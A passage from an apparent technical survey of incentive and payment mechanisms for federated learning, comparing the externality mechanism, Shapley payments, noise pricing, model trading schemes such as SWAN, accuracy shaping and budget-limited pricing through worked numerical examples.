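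Sharma and Teneketzis had already solved the problem of the arbitrary prices in 2012, for networks in which each user's action affects some of the others. Their scheme builds on one that Leonid Hurwicz published in 1979. Every user proposes an amount for each action that affects it and names a price for that action. The action is set at the average of the proposals, and a user's tax has three parts:

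- the amount of the action times a personal price, which is the difference between the prices that the next two users in the circle named
- a penalty equal to the user's own named price times the squared gap between its proposal and the next user's
- a rebate equal to the penalty that the next user pays

The penalty gives users a reason to name a price of zero unless their proposals agree. At an equilibrium, the penalties and rebates are all zero, and only the personal prices remain. The taxes sum to zero whatever messages the users send. Sharma and Teneketzis prove that every equilibrium maximizes welfare and that every optimum results from some equilibrium. They leave open how users would find an equilibrium.

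### The externality mechanism

Alkarmi and colleagues bring this scheme to federated learning and call it the externality mechanism. Client i's benefit depends on the useful data it can draw on:

X_i = Σ w_ij s_j

a_i = 1 − (1 + X_i)^(−q)

Here s_j is the number of examples that client j contributes and w_ij is how useful they are to client i, with a client's own data counting in full. The number q, between 0 and 1, determines how fast the benefit grows. Client i's cost per example is γ_i. As before, a client that leaves has only its own data to train on.

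Clients send proposals and prices as above. The personal price that client i ends up paying for another client's data is what one more of those examples is worth to it. For its own data, the price is that worth minus its cost. Working these prices into the tax gives a simple net payment:

p_i = γ_i s_i − m_i X_i

The server reimburses the client's full cost, then charges it m_i, the value of one more useful example, for every useful example it receives, including its own. If clients in the ten-client example could train partially, each would contribute 0.39 of a client's training. The server would reimburse each client 9.75 and charge it 3.90 · 2.5 = 9.75 for the model, so the net payment would be zero.

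The mechanism requires every client's data to benefit at least three clients, including itself, because a client's price has to come from two others, as in the circle of organisations. Hospitals with a common speciality would easily meet this condition, but a hospital whose data help only one partner would not. Alkarmi and colleagues suggest that such pairs negotiate directly.

No client does worse under this mechanism than it would by training alone, because it pays no more for each useful example. A lone client pays γ_i per useful example. In the federation it pays m_i, which is at most γ_i at the optimum, because the last example's total value to all clients equals its cost and the other clients' share of that value is not negative. In the ten-client example, a client that trains alone pays 25 for a model worth 30, while in the federation it pays 2.5 for each participant.

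### Shapley payments and too much data

An alternative rule divides the total value of the model according to the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. A client's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the total value when clients join one at a time, taken over all possible joining orders. The server pays each client its Shapley value minus the benefit it already gets from the model. *You Get What You Give* (Murhekar, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as a fair rule that balances the budget, and reports better fairness and efficiency than the baselines in experiments.

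In the ten-client example, this rule makes all ten clients join. A client that doesn't train adds nothing, so its Shapley value is zero and it pays the full value of the model. The participants share the total value equally, and each ends up with 10 · v(K)/K − 25. With four participants, each gets 95. A fifth client joins because it would get 75 instead of nothing, and even the tenth gets 29.5 by joining. Welfare falls from 380 with four participants to 295.5 with ten.

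The tenth client adds 5.5 to the total value when the other nine already train. The Shapley rule credits it with 54.5, the average of the gains from joining first (300), second (100), third (50), fourth (30) and so on through tenth. All ten clients would therefore train if the cost to each were at most 54.5, although including the tenth is worthwhile only if that cost is at most 5.5.

Alkarmi and colleagues prove the general result for divisible contributions. Under the Shapley rule, a client adds data until the marginal effect on its Shapley value equals its cost. This effect is a weighted average of the extra data's value to all the smaller groups the client could have joined. Smaller groups have less data, so an extra example is worth more to them, and the average is always higher than the example's value to the full group. The client therefore adds data past the point where it is worth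 the cost. No equilibrium in which every client contributes some but not all of its data maximizes welfare (their Theorem 1).

The welfare loss can be small. With three identical clients, q = 0.5 and a cost of 0.001 per example, the paper's formulas give an optimum of 130 examples in total and a Shapley equilibrium of 250. Welfare is only 1.8% lower at the equilibrium, because the extra examples add little cost and still improve the model a little. In the ten-client example, with much higher costs, the loss is 22%.

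Shapley payments can also leave a client worse off than training alone, even when no client's data do any harm. Suppose client B's data help both A and B, while A's data help only A. With the value curve of the ten-client example and one unit of data from each, A would gain 30 by training alone. If A comes after B in the order, its data add only 10, since B's are already there. A's Shapley value is the average, 20, so A loses 10 by joining, and B is credited with the rest of the total value. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with identical clients, but find cases of it in numerical experiments with three non-identical clients.

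The Shapley value is also hard to compute. According to *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026), an exact calculation for N clients has to evaluate 2^N groups, which becomes impractical above about 20 clients, and sampling methods still need thousands of computationally intensive evaluations.

### Fairness, simulations and harmful data

In exchange, the Shapley rule provides reciprocity, meaning that every client's benefit, including payments, is at least its Shapley value. The externality mechanism achieves this when identical clients contribute equal amounts. For three clients whose data differed in usefulness, Alkarmi and colleagues calculated ratios of benefit to Shapley value of 0.995, 1.39 and 0.80 under the externality mechanism. When one client's data also harmed another, the ratios were 0.92, 3.38 and 0.68.

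Perfect reciprocity is impossible at the optimum of the ten-client example, even though the clients are identical, because each client either trains or doesn't, and only four train. Under the equal split, each participant's benefit is 48 + 15 = 63, about half its Shapley value of 120, while the other six get 38 each despite having a Shapley value of zero. Whether this is unfair is debatable, since all ten have the same payoff after costs and the Shapley rule ignores costs.

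In the paper's simulations, three identical clients always supplied more data under the Shapley rule than under the externality mechanism, but their total welfare was lower. This held across a range of costs and growth rates, and the welfare gap was largest when value grew fastest with data. The simulations don't test whether clients would reach the externality mechanism's equilibrium, because Alkarmi and colleagues computed the welfare optimum directly and assigned it to the mechanism, relying on the theorem that the equilibrium and the optimum coincide.

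They also trained real models on MNIST with three clients, each holding 400 images spread evenly over the ten digits. At a cost of 0.001 per image, the two rules gave similar welfare. At 0.01, the Shapley rule gave slightly higher accuracy but lower welfare, and some clients would have done better alone. This last result conflicts with the paper's theorem, which implies that identical clients like these never prefer to leave at an equilibrium. The clients' contributions kept fluctuating, so they may not have reached an equilibrium. Alternatively, real accuracy may not follow the assumed curve. The experiment is better evidence that the Shapley rule collects too much data than it is for the results on which clients stay, although the paper presents it as confirming the theory.

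Some data make other clients' models worse, for example when hospitals label their scans by different protocols. Alkarmi and colleagues allow for this by letting w_ij be negative. If a client's data harm the others on balance, the optimal price m_i exceeds the client's cost γ_i, and the client does better training alone. Proposition 1 in their paper shows that, under a few conditions, a client prefers the externality mechanism to training alone exactly when the net effect of its data on the others is not negative.

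The Shapley rule also accounts for what the client receives. In an experiment with four clients, one slightly harmed the other three. If the others harmed it too, the Shapley rule compensated it enough to keep it in. If it benefited from their data, the rule drove it out unless it clearly benefited them in return.

### Pricing the noise that clients add

A client can also harm others by adding noise to its updates for privacy, and the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large, as noted earlier. *Regulating Clients' Noise Adding in Federated Learning without Verification* (Hong and Duan, 2023) proposes a way to price this noise.

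The server can't charge directly for noise, because it sees only the finished update. Hong and Duan charge for the distance between a client's update and the average of all updates:

charge = β_i · (own update − average update)² − refund

A client with noise level σ_i has an expected squared distance of ((N − 1)/N)² · σ_i², plus a small amount due to the other clients' noise. If ten clients have the same noise level σ and one doubles its own, its expected charge rises from 0.9β_iσ² to 3.33β_iσ². The server sets β_i so that a little more noise raises the client's expected charge by as much as it harms the others. The charge is therefore a Pigouvian tax on noise, which the server can't observe. By Proposition 4, clients then choose the socially optimal noise levels.

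The refund is meant to return the expected charges to the clients, so that the budget balances on average. The paper's formula can't do this, because the refund it gives is proportional to the noise level, while the charges are proportional to the square of the noise level. A server that knows the optimal noise levels could still compute the correct amount.

A more serious limit is that the expected distance accounts only for noise. This assumes that all the updates would be the same without noise, which is roughly true if the clients have similar data. A hospital with unusual patients would pay because its updates differ from the others, even if it added no noise and its data were especially useful.

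Proposition 4 also requires the server to know how much each client cares about privacy. For when the server doesn't know this, Hong and Duan add a reward for truthful reports and analyse two kinds of client, those with high and low privacy concern. The server still needs to know how common each kind is. In simulations with 100 clients, pricing lowered the total cost most when the two kinds were equally common.

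### What each rule needs to know

| Rule | What the server needs to know | What clients choose in the proof | Whole clients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat reward | Cost, and value of the last and next client | Whether to train | Yes, if identical with diminishing returns |
| Schedule of external effects | Value of each newcomer to the others | Whether to train | Yes, but can stop at a poor group |
| Groves payments | Only what clients report | What to report | Yes |
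| Tang and Wong | Data sizes and hardware speeds | Rounds, the same for all | No, rounds are fractional |
| Murhekar and colleagues | Every client's cost per example | Amount of data | Only shown above for identical clients |
| Externality mechanism | Which clients' data affect which others | Amount of data | No |
| Shapley payments | Value of the model for every possible group | Amount of data | Misses the optimum in the example |
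| Noise pricing | Privacy concerns | Noise level | Not about participation |

The rules that require little information about costs and values still assume that clients know their own. This is a demanding assumption for organisations that struggle to say what a better test score is worth to their business. Even with full information, the best contributions may be hard to find. Procaccia and colleagues prove that when clients with different data each need to reach a certain accuracy, computing the contributions with the lowest total cost is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

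The externality mechanism's proofs assume that contributions can vary continuously and that benefits are concave. The payment formula and the comparison with training alone also assume that every client contributes some, but not all, of what it has. A yes-or-no choice about training violates this because a client contributes either nothing or everything. Sharma and Teneketzis mention an application in which the action is a whole number, the number of times an advertisement appears, and treat their continuous model as an approximation.

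Personal prices can often still lead clients to the optimum when the number of participants must be a whole number. Suppose only that number matters, each participant costs c, and every client's value has diminishing returns. At the optimum, the last participant adds at least c to the clients' total value, and one more would add at most c. The server can therefore set each client's price per participant between the value it gets from the last participant and the value it would get from one more, with the prices summing to c. At these prices, every client wants the optimal number of participants. It has not been proved that the message exchange, which averages everyone's proposals, would reach these prices when clients can't participate fractionally.

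If a model is useless below a certain quality, suitable prices may not exist. Suppose three clients share a model, and each participant costs 8. Two of the clients value the model at 10 with one participant and gain nothing from a second. The third values it at 10 but needs two participants to get any value. Welfare is 12 with one participant and 14 with two. But the first two clients accept a second participant only if it costs them nothing, so the third would have to pay 8 for each participant, or 16 for a model worth 10. A schedule again solves the problem. The first two clients pay 4 each for the first participant, the third pays 8 for the second, and all three gain.

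## Charging clients that use the model without training it

A flat reward of 22.5 brings in the right four of the ten clients but costs the server 90. Procaccia and colleagues propose refunding each client's full cost of supplying data. No client gains by lying under this rule, but it would cost the server 100 here. The natural way to raise the money is to charge the ten clients that use the model. If each pays 9, a client that trains ends up with 48 − 25 + 22.5 − 9 = 36.5, and a client that doesn't gets 48 − 9 = 39. All ten are better off than without payments, when one client gets 5 and the rest get 30.

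But a client that refuses to pay does better still. If it can use the model anyway, it keeps the full 48.

### Why clients leave a scheme that taxes them

Economists long designed payment schemes for public goods as if everyone had to take part. Saijo and Yamato (2008) drop that assumption in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*. In their two-stage game, each person first decides whether to sign up. Those who sign up then run a scheme that picks the best outcome for its members and charges them for it, while outsiders enjoy the result without paying.

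The table applies this game to the ten-client example. Members split the training costs equally, and outsiders never train.

| Clients signed up | Members that train | Payoff to each member | Payoff to one that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 38 | 48 |
| 9 | 4 | 36.9 | 45 |
| 8 | 3 | 35.6 | 45 |
| 4 | 2 | 27.5 | 40 |
| 3 | 2 | 23.3 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Members gain by leaving until only one remains (the omitted rows follow the same pattern). That member trains at its own expense, so the scheme ends in the unpaid outcome, with a welfare of 275.

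Saijo and Yamato prove a general version for Lindahl schemes, in which each member pays a personal price per unit of the good, as under the externality mechanism. Suppose that n identical people each value an amount y of the good at β · ln y. Each member pays β, and together they supply nβ. A member who leaves saves β but loses β · ln(n/(n − 1)) in value, because the supply falls to (n − 1)β. The loss is largest when n is 2, at about 0.69β, and shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If the members' values differ but keep this logarithmic form, at least one member would still rather be outside.

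A member might stay if it feared that its departure would lead others to leave. In this model, it has to expect at least six of the other nine to leave if there are ten identical members, and at least 63 of the other 99 if there are 100. The usual definition of individual rationality assumes the extreme case, in which everyone leaves and no public good is produced. Tang and Wong's weak guarantee makes the same assumption.

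Voluntary participation works better for projects that are either built or not built. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) let people choose whether to take part, and those who do then bargain freely. Suppose a project costs 100 and is worth 48 to each of ten people. If three take part, they pay 33.3 each, and none of them leaves, because the project would be worth only 96 to the remaining two and they would drop it. The project goes ahead efficiently, with seven free riders. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) find that efficient equilibria exist for such projects, but that full participation can fail when the amount provided can vary. Dixit and Olson nevertheless find outcomes that range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium. A shared model that improves a little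 with each participant is closer to the variable case (see the table).

Laboratory evidence is mixed. Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, had people play Dixit and Olson's game, and the outcome was not fully efficient. Saijo and Yamato describe other experiments, on plain voluntary contributions, in which cooperation emerged through spiteful behaviour, which their theory doesn't predict. *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation* gives an argument against elaborate schemes by showing that, when people can stay out, plain contributions may supply more of the good than any efficient mechanism because people are more likely to take part.

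Dixit and Olson's remedy is a form of coercion. The server of a federated network usually can't force clients to pay, as a government can force taxpayers, but it can refuse to give them the model.

### Why the price has to come first

A model is excludable if the server can withhold it from clients that neither train nor pay. Withholding it is wasteful, but the server only needs to threaten to do so. Under that threat, a client that refuses to pay gives up a model worth 48 to avoid paying 9 or 10.

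The threat can fail if clients expect to bargain later. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, give the example of two families on an island without electricity. Each values a high-quality cable at 24 and a low-quality one at 20, and the cables cost 32 and 25. Buying the better cable together leaves each family with 8. If family A refuses to contribute, family B can buy a cable alone and then sell access, with the two families splitting the value of access equally. B gets 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 from the better cable and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 from the cheaper one, so it buys the cheaper one. A then gets 10 instead of 8, so it gains by refusing, and the island ends up with the worse cable.

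The same thing can happen with a trained model, because once training is over the server gains from selling a copy at any price above zero. The harm depends on the outsider's bargaining power. In the ten-client example, a client gains by leaving only if it can later keep more than 38/48, or 79%, of the model's value. In Ellingsen and Paltseva's main model, slightly more than half is enough in a large group. The server can remove the problem by fixing a price before training and never lowering it. *Confining the Coase Theorem*, the published successor to Ellingsen and Paltseva's paper, finds efficient outcomes for two parties but not always for more. It points to collective ownership of assets as a way to prevent free riding, which for federated learning could mean that the consortium owns the model.

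Excludability also depends on whether clients pass their copies of the model to outsiders. If a client does, the outsider's share rises to 100% and the free-rider problem returns.

### Abstain, join or buy

Li and colleagues build their mechanism on an excludable model. In both versions of the paper, a client has three choices:

| Choice | Payoff to a type-i client |
|---|---|
| Abstain: no training, no model | 0 |
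| Join the training and get the model | U(ε) − C_i + r_i |
| Buy the finished model | U(ε) − p |

Here p is the price of the model and r_i is the reward for a type-i client that trains. The reward can be negative, in which case the client pays to join. The platform doesn't seek a profit and passes the buyers' money on to the participants. Li and colleagues' 2024 version requires total rewards to equal the buyers' total payments, while their 2026 version lets the platform add its own money.

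The authors call this "model trading" and compare it with ordinary federated learning, in which only clients that train get the model. In the ten-client example, letting clients buy the model raises the best possible welfare from 295.5 to 380.

For identical clients with diminishing returns, a fixed price p for buyers and a fixed reward r for participants are enough. If p is 9 and r is 13.5, the six buyers pay 54, which is what the four participants receive. A buyer that switched to joining would get 50 − 25 + 13.5 = 38.5 instead of 39, and a participant that switched to buying would get 45 − 9 = 36 instead of 36.5. No client gains by abstaining either, so four participants are an equilibrium. The difference in payments between joining and buying is 22.5, the same as the earlier flat reward, but the buyers now fund it.

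### Giving every client the same share of welfare

Li and colleagues' 2026 mechanism, SWAN, uses a price and rewards that change with the number of participants:

p = U(ε) − τ[L(K) − L₀]

r_i = C_i − U(ε) + τ[L(K) − L₀]

L is welfare plus the term for an error limit, as in the search for the optimum. L₀ is the lowest value L can take for any set of participants, and τ is a fixed ratio. A buyer's payoff is U(ε) − p = τ[L(K) − L₀]. A participant's payoff is U(ε) − C_i + r_i. Substituting the formula for r_i cancels the participant's cost and the model's value, leaving the same payoff as a buyer's, τ[L(K) − L₀].

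So for any given set of participants, joining and buying give a client the same payoff, and the client can affect only L. It gains by joining if its training would raise welfare and by buying if its training would lower welfare. This is the external-effect principle, except that each client receives a fixed fraction of the change in welfare instead of all of it.

The ratio τ is set so that the money adds up at the optimum:

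τ = (W*/N) / (L(K*) − L₀)

Each client then receives W*/N. All the payoffs together equal W*, which is exactly what the clients produce, so the payments cancel. In the ten-client example without an error limit, L is W, the lowest welfare is 0 and τ is 38/380 = 0.1:

| Participants | Price | Reward | Payoff to every client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 38 |
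| 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 25 | 0 | 29.5 |

With four participants, the six buyers pay 60 in total, the participants receive 60 in total, and everyone ends up with 38. The payments are the same as in the equal split of costs, but a client can no longer avoid them and keep the model. They also settle who trains, because participants and buyers do equally well. Without payments, every client wanted someone else to do the work.

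The price has to vary. If the server posted a fixed price of 10 and a fixed reward of 15, a client that joined would no longer push the price up for itself. Each client would gain from the slightly better model, so all ten would train and no buyers would be left to fund the rewards.

No client would rather train alone, either, at least when there is no error limit. One option is for client i to do all the training and share its model with everyone, and the optimum is at least as good as that. W*/N is therefore at least U(ε_i) − C_i/N, where ε_i is the client's error when it trains alone. This is no less than the U(ε_i) − C_i it would get by itself.

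The 2024 mechanism, SEMTS, uses the same basic rule. When some clients have so much data that mismatch eventually makes their participation harmful, SEMTS charges each client that uses the model without training it the total training cost divided by N, or the model's full value if that is lower. Each participant gets its own cost back minus the same amount. In the ten-client example, this again gives 10 and 15. SWAN adds the error limit and the ratio τ.

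An error limit can force the clients to train a model that costs more than it is worth. Suppose training costs 130 per participant and a regulator requires at least four participants. The model is then worth 480 in total but costs 520 to train. In ordinary federated learning, the server would have to add 82 per participant, or 328 in total. With trading, the six other clients pay up to 48 each, and the server adds only 40. SWAN handles such cases by making τ almost zero, so that clients barely gain and the server covers the deficit.

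### What the server has to know

The reward refunds each type's cost C_i, so the server has to know it. Even a small error can change how many clients train, because each client's share of the extra welfare is small. If training costs 26 and the server estimates 25, a fourth participant would lose 1 and gain only 0.5 from its share, so only three clients train. A flat reward based on the wrong cost has the same problem.

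Refunding costs also weakens clients' incentive to reduce them. Suppose one of the four participants finds a way to cut its training cost from 25 to 15, and the server learns of it. Welfare rises by 10, but that client's payoff rises by only 1, the same as every other client's.

All clients must also value the model equally. Li and colleagues leave differences in value to future work. Suppose one of the ten clients values the model at a sixth of what the others do, or 8 when four clients train. At a price of 10, that client does not buy the model. This wastes 8 in value, because giving it a copy would have cost nothing, and the buyers' payments fall 10 short of the rewards. A lower price for that client would solve both problems, but the others would then have a reason to claim that the model is worth little to them.

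### Types that should train together or not at all

Giving each client a share of welfare is a poor incentive when welfare is positive only with many participants. Suppose there are ten identical clients with similar data, each with a participation cost of 40, and the total value is 6K² when K of them participate. This value fits Li and colleagues' assumption that each improvement is worth more than the last (it corresponds to σ² = 0 and U proportional to ε⁻²). Welfare is 6K² − 40K, which is −34 with one participant, stays negative up to six and reaches 200 with ten. If every client received a tenth of welfare, no client would join first, because doing so would lower its own share from 0 to −3.4.

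SWAN therefore replaces L with an interpolation, θ(K), when no type's data size is above dγ²/σ². In that case, by Proposition 1, every type should be fully in or fully out. θ equals L at those all-or-none points. In between, it is a weighted average of them, calculated as if each type took part as a whole with probability K_i/N_i. With one type it is a straight line from welfare with nobody to welfare with everybody:

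θ(K) = (1 − K/N) · L(0) + (K/N) · L(N)

| Participants | Welfare | θ | Payoff to every client | Money the server must add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 50 |
| 3 | −66 | 60 | 9.5 | 161 |
| 5 | −50 | 100 | 12.5 | 175 |
| 7 | 14 | 140 | 15.5 | 141 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 20 | 0 |

Each client that joins now raises θ by 20 and its own payoff by 1.5, whatever the others do. All ten join, and the server pays nothing. But the clients must believe that the server would pay up to 175 if some of them didn't join. Theorem 3 guarantees SWAN a balanced budget only at the optimum. A non-profit platform without reserves couldn't credibly promise those payments.

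The interpolation also depends on the all-or-none result being correct. With σ² = 0, SWAN would also interpolate in the original ten-client example, where the value curve flattens and four participants are best. The interpolated line runs from 0 to 295.5, so all ten clients would train. Payments based on welfare itself lead to four participants.

### Two types that wait for each other

With more than one type, θ no longer rises steadily. Split the ten clients into two types of five whose data sizes are nearly identical, say 100 and 101 examples, and keep the value at 6K² and the cost at 40. At the all-or-none points, welfare is:

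| | Type 2 stays out | Type 2 trains |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 stays out | 0 | −50 |
| Type 1 trains | −50 | 200 |

Write s and t for the shares of the two types that train. The interpolation is then

θ = −50s − 50t + 300st

If nobody trains, the first client to join raises s from 0 to 0.2 and lowers θ by 10. Its payoff would fall from 4.96 to 4.21, so no client joins. Zero participation is therefore a Nash equilibrium, with a welfare of 0 instead of 200. In this equilibrium, the server would also have to pay each client 4.96 even though no model exists.

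This counterexample, which appears in neither paper, assumes that clients know the payment rule and one another's choices. Li and colleagues state in Theorem 3 that SWAN achieves the optimum and give the proof in an online appendix. Clients in their model have incomplete information, meaning they don't know one another's private details, so the result may rest on an assumption about what clients expect. In the counterexample, a type-1 client gains from joining if it expects more than a sixth of type-2 clients to train. If each client thinks the others have a 50% chance of training, all ten join. If each expects nobody to train, nobody does.

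The bad equilibrium is fragile, because one type-1 client training at a small loss would make it worthwhile for the type-2 clients to join. A later section covers general ways to get clients out of such equilibria. The equilibrium also depends partly on how the server grouped the clients. If the server had counted all ten as one type, θ would have been the straight line and the bad equilibrium would not have existed. Types with very different data or costs can't be merged this way.

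Alkarmi and colleagues count a mechanism as socially optimal only if every Nash equilibrium maximizes welfare, and as budget balanced only if every Nash equilibrium balances the budget. Under full information, SWAN fails both tests in this example. It still has the optimum as one of its equilibria, and no client would leave it.

### What the experiments compare

Li and colleagues tested SWAN on the 20 Raspberry Pis described earlier, with training costs proportional to each client's data. On CIFAR-10 the clients' data differed: the ten clients with the least data held one kind of object each, the five in the middle held five kinds, and the five largest held all ten. The reported gains are relative to the best outcome that ordinary federated learning could reach:

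| Dataset | What varied | Welfare | Platform's incentive cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Cost per example | 352.42% higher | 93.07% lower |
| MNIST | Error limit | 100.48% higher | 79.38% lower |
| CIFAR-10 | Cost per example | 89.94% higher | 67.51% lower |
| CIFAR-10 | Error limit | 109.72% higher | eliminated |

The 2024 paper had reported welfare gains of 148.86% on MNIST and 300% on CIFAR-10 over the same baseline.

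Much of these gains comes from comparing against ordinary federated learning, where clients that don't train get nothing. Giving those clients a copy of the model raises its total value even without carefully chosen payments. If only the five largest clients trained, sharing their model with all 20 would multiply its total value by four. Any rule that got the same clients to train and let the others buy the model would show the same gain.

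The comparison with rival payment rules is a better test of SWAN itself, because every rule in it lets clients buy the model. One rival models clients whose expectations about the group change over time. The other sets the price equal to the model's full value and pays fixed rewards. Both came close to SWAN when training costs were low but fell behind as costs rose, and the fixed-reward rule stopped attracting participants. On MNIST, the fixed-reward rule also worked only if the permitted error was at least 1.332, while SWAN could meet stricter limits. SWAN's lead was larger on CIFAR-10, where the clients' data differed.

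The sizes of the gains also depend on Li and colleagues' steep value curve, 40 · ε⁻¹⁶. At the error limits used when costs varied, the model is worth 0.33 to each client for MNIST (limit 1.35) and about 1,420 for CIFAR-10 (limit 0.8). Li and colleagues write that other curves lead to the same insights, but the percentages would change.

The formula for τ guarantees that the incentive cost is zero at the optimum whenever welfare is positive, so that result is not an independent finding either. The devices really trained the models, but they had no owners deciding whether to join. The experiment therefore tests how much the chosen participants' model is worth under the assumed curve, not whether hospitals or phone owners would respond to the price as predicted.

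### Paying in accuracy instead of money

A server can also partially exclude clients. Karimireddy and colleagues propose accuracy shaping, which uses no payments and gives a less accurate model to clients that contribute little. The server can produce such a model by training on only part of the data or by adding noise.

Each client i has a cost c_i per example and would collect m_i* examples if it worked alone. The accuracy it receives depends on its contribution m_i as follows:

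- Up to m_i*, it gets the accuracy that its own data would produce.
- Beyond m_i*, each extra example raises its accuracy by slightly more than c_i.
- This continues until it receives the full model, trained on everyone's data.

A client would collect the first m_i* examples anyway. After that, the marginal gain from its own data would no longer cover the cost of collecting more, so the server makes up the difference with other clients' data. The client keeps contributing until it can earn no more accuracy. At this equilibrium, every client receives the full model, and the server never has to carry out its threat to provide a worse one.

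The earlier accuracy curve, 0.9 − 2√(81/m), shows what this does to ten clients that all have a cost of 0.000072 per example and value accuracy at one unit:

| | Total examples | Accuracy | Clients' total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the full model unconditionally | 2,500 | 54% | 5.22 |
| Highest welfare for the clients | 11,600 | 73% | 6.49 |
| Accuracy shaping | 65,200 | 83% | 3.60 |

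Accuracy shaping collects 26 times as much data as unconditional sharing but leaves the clients worse off. Karimireddy and colleagues intend it to maximise data, not the clients' welfare. They prove that each client's payoff is the same as if it worked alone, here 0.36, and that the whole benefit of collaboration goes into a better model for end users. They suggest that more data will arguably serve society best in the long run. In the example, accuracy shaping beats unconditional sharing only if end users value accuracy at more than 5.6 units in total. For 65,200 examples to be the best amount, they would have to value it at about 123 units, 12 times as much as the ten clients together do.

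The server can also use the same threat to maximize the clients' welfare without any payment. Suppose it gives the full model to any client that contributes at least 1,160 examples, and gives any other client only the model that its own data would produce. If all ten clients contribute exactly 1,160, each gets a payoff of 0.65, and none gains by contributing more or less. This works because the clients can share the task in small, equal parts. When each client must either train fully or not at all, as in the first example, exclusion without payments makes all ten train, six more than is best.

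Accuracy shaping preserves clients' incentive to cut costs, which SWAN nearly removes. A client with a lower cost per example does better alone, and so it also does better in the scheme. But the server must know the costs or be able to verify them. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that this is sometimes realistic, since anyone can estimate the cost of driving a car to record data. They also extend the scheme to costs that the server can't verify, but this version has to leave clients some extra benefit for reporting their costs truthfully.

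Accuracy shaping can also fail on problems where no client would find it worthwhile to collect data alone. With enough clients it can collect some data, but zero contributions remain an equilibrium because there is then nothing to share. Karimireddy and colleagues consider that outcome unlikely because it gives clients lower utility. But by their theorem, clients get only the utility they would get alone, which is zero here, so the equilibrium with contributions is better for them only by the tiny bonus the server adds for each example. Their other suggestion, that the platform commit to contributing some data itself, is more convincing.

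In their model, clients hand over their data. A federated server sees only updates, so it has to judge contributions differently. *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025) describes several attempts. One server scores each client's model in every round and sends back models of different quality. Another builds the models for high contributors from a larger share of the updates, and a third gives clients tokens to spend on the updated model. The paper argues that organisations often care more about a better model than about money, but warns that test scores can misjudge a client whose data differ from the rest. For example, a hospital with rare cases might get the worst model even though its data were the hardest to replace.

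## Limited budgets and private costs: posted prices and auctions

Most of the payments described so far require the server to know the clients' training costs and to be able to afford the best group of clients. But a company that trains a model on its customers' phones may have a fixed budget, and only the customers know their own costs. The company can post prices and let customers respond, or collect bids and choose among them.

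### Paying clients for how often they join

*Incentive Mechanism Design for Unbiased Federated Learning with Randomized Client Participation* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2023) studies a server that spends a fixed budget B. Client n chooses a probability q_n of joining each round. The server sets a price P_n for that client and pays it P_n · q_n. Participation costs the client c_n · q_n², so the marginal cost rises with q_n. The client may also want the model for its own use, and v_n is what it would pay per unit reduction in the model's loss.

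If some clients join more often than others, ordinary averaging biases the model towards their data. Luo and colleagues correct this by dividing each client's update by its probability of joining. The updates of a client that joins a quarter of the rounds therefore count four times as much, so on average the model changes as if every client had trained.

The correction makes training noisier, because some updates arrive rarely and carry a large weight. Luo and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting loss after R rounds:

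loss − lowest possible loss ≤ (1/R) · [α · Σ (1 − q_n) · a_n² · G_n² / q_n + β]

Here a_n is the client's share of all the examples, and G_n limits the size of its gradients, the changes to the model computed from its data at each training step. α and β depend on the task but not on how often clients join. The factor (1 − q_n)/q_n is 0 for a client that always joins, 1 for one that joins half the time and 9 for one that joins a tenth of the time. It grows without limit as q_n approaches zero, so the server has to include every client at least occasionally. JSAM, the 2026 scheme that sets a selection probability for each client, allows some of these probabilities to be zero.

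The server cannot know the true loss before training, so it minimises this upper limit. The proof assumes that each client's loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, which holds for logistic regression with a standard penalty on large parameters but not for neural networks.

### What each client charges or pays

Luo and colleagues treat the problem as a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game. The server announces prices first, and it chooses them by working out how each client would respond. Write A_n for α · a_n² · G_n² / R, which measures how much the model suffers when client n is often absent. The client's best response satisfies

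P_n = 2c_n · q_n − v_n · A_n / q_n²

The price makes up the difference between a client's cost of joining slightly more often and what the resulting improvement in the model is worth to that client.

The server can now choose the probabilities directly, as long as the payments they require stay within the budget. In terms of 1/q_n, the average number of rounds from one appearance to the next, the upper limit is linear and the budget constraint is convex, so a standard solver finds the optimum directly. This makes it unnecessary to search over possible values of the clients' total cost, as Luo and colleagues do after calling the problem non-convex.

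For clients that join some but not all rounds, the solution is

q_n³ = A_n · (h − v_n) / (4c_n)

P_n = A_n · (h − 3v_n) / (2q_n²)

where h is the same for all clients and depends on the budget. A client with eight times the cost of another joins half as often and gets four times the price. The server pays more for expensive clients because it can't leave their data out.

The price turns negative when v_n is more than a third of h, and the client then pays the server. The table shows four clients that differ only in v_n, with A_n = 1, c_n = 1 and h = 0.5:

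| Value placed on the model, v_n | Probability of joining | Price | Payment to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | −1.47 | −0.54 |

The server pays the first two clients 0.72 in total and collects 0.66 from the others, so it needs a budget of only 0.054.

Real clients probably would not pay. Clients pay here because the upper limit on the loss grows without bound as a client stops joining, and a client that cares about the model will pay a lot to avoid that. In practice, leaving out one client's data would make the model worse for that client, but only by a finite amount. The client that values the model most also has a strong reason to hide that value. If it convinced the server that its v_n was zero, a server with the same budget would offer it a price of 0.82 instead of −1.47. Luo and colleagues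 assume that the server knows every client's cost and value, and leave private information to future work.

### The server's optimum is not the welfare optimum

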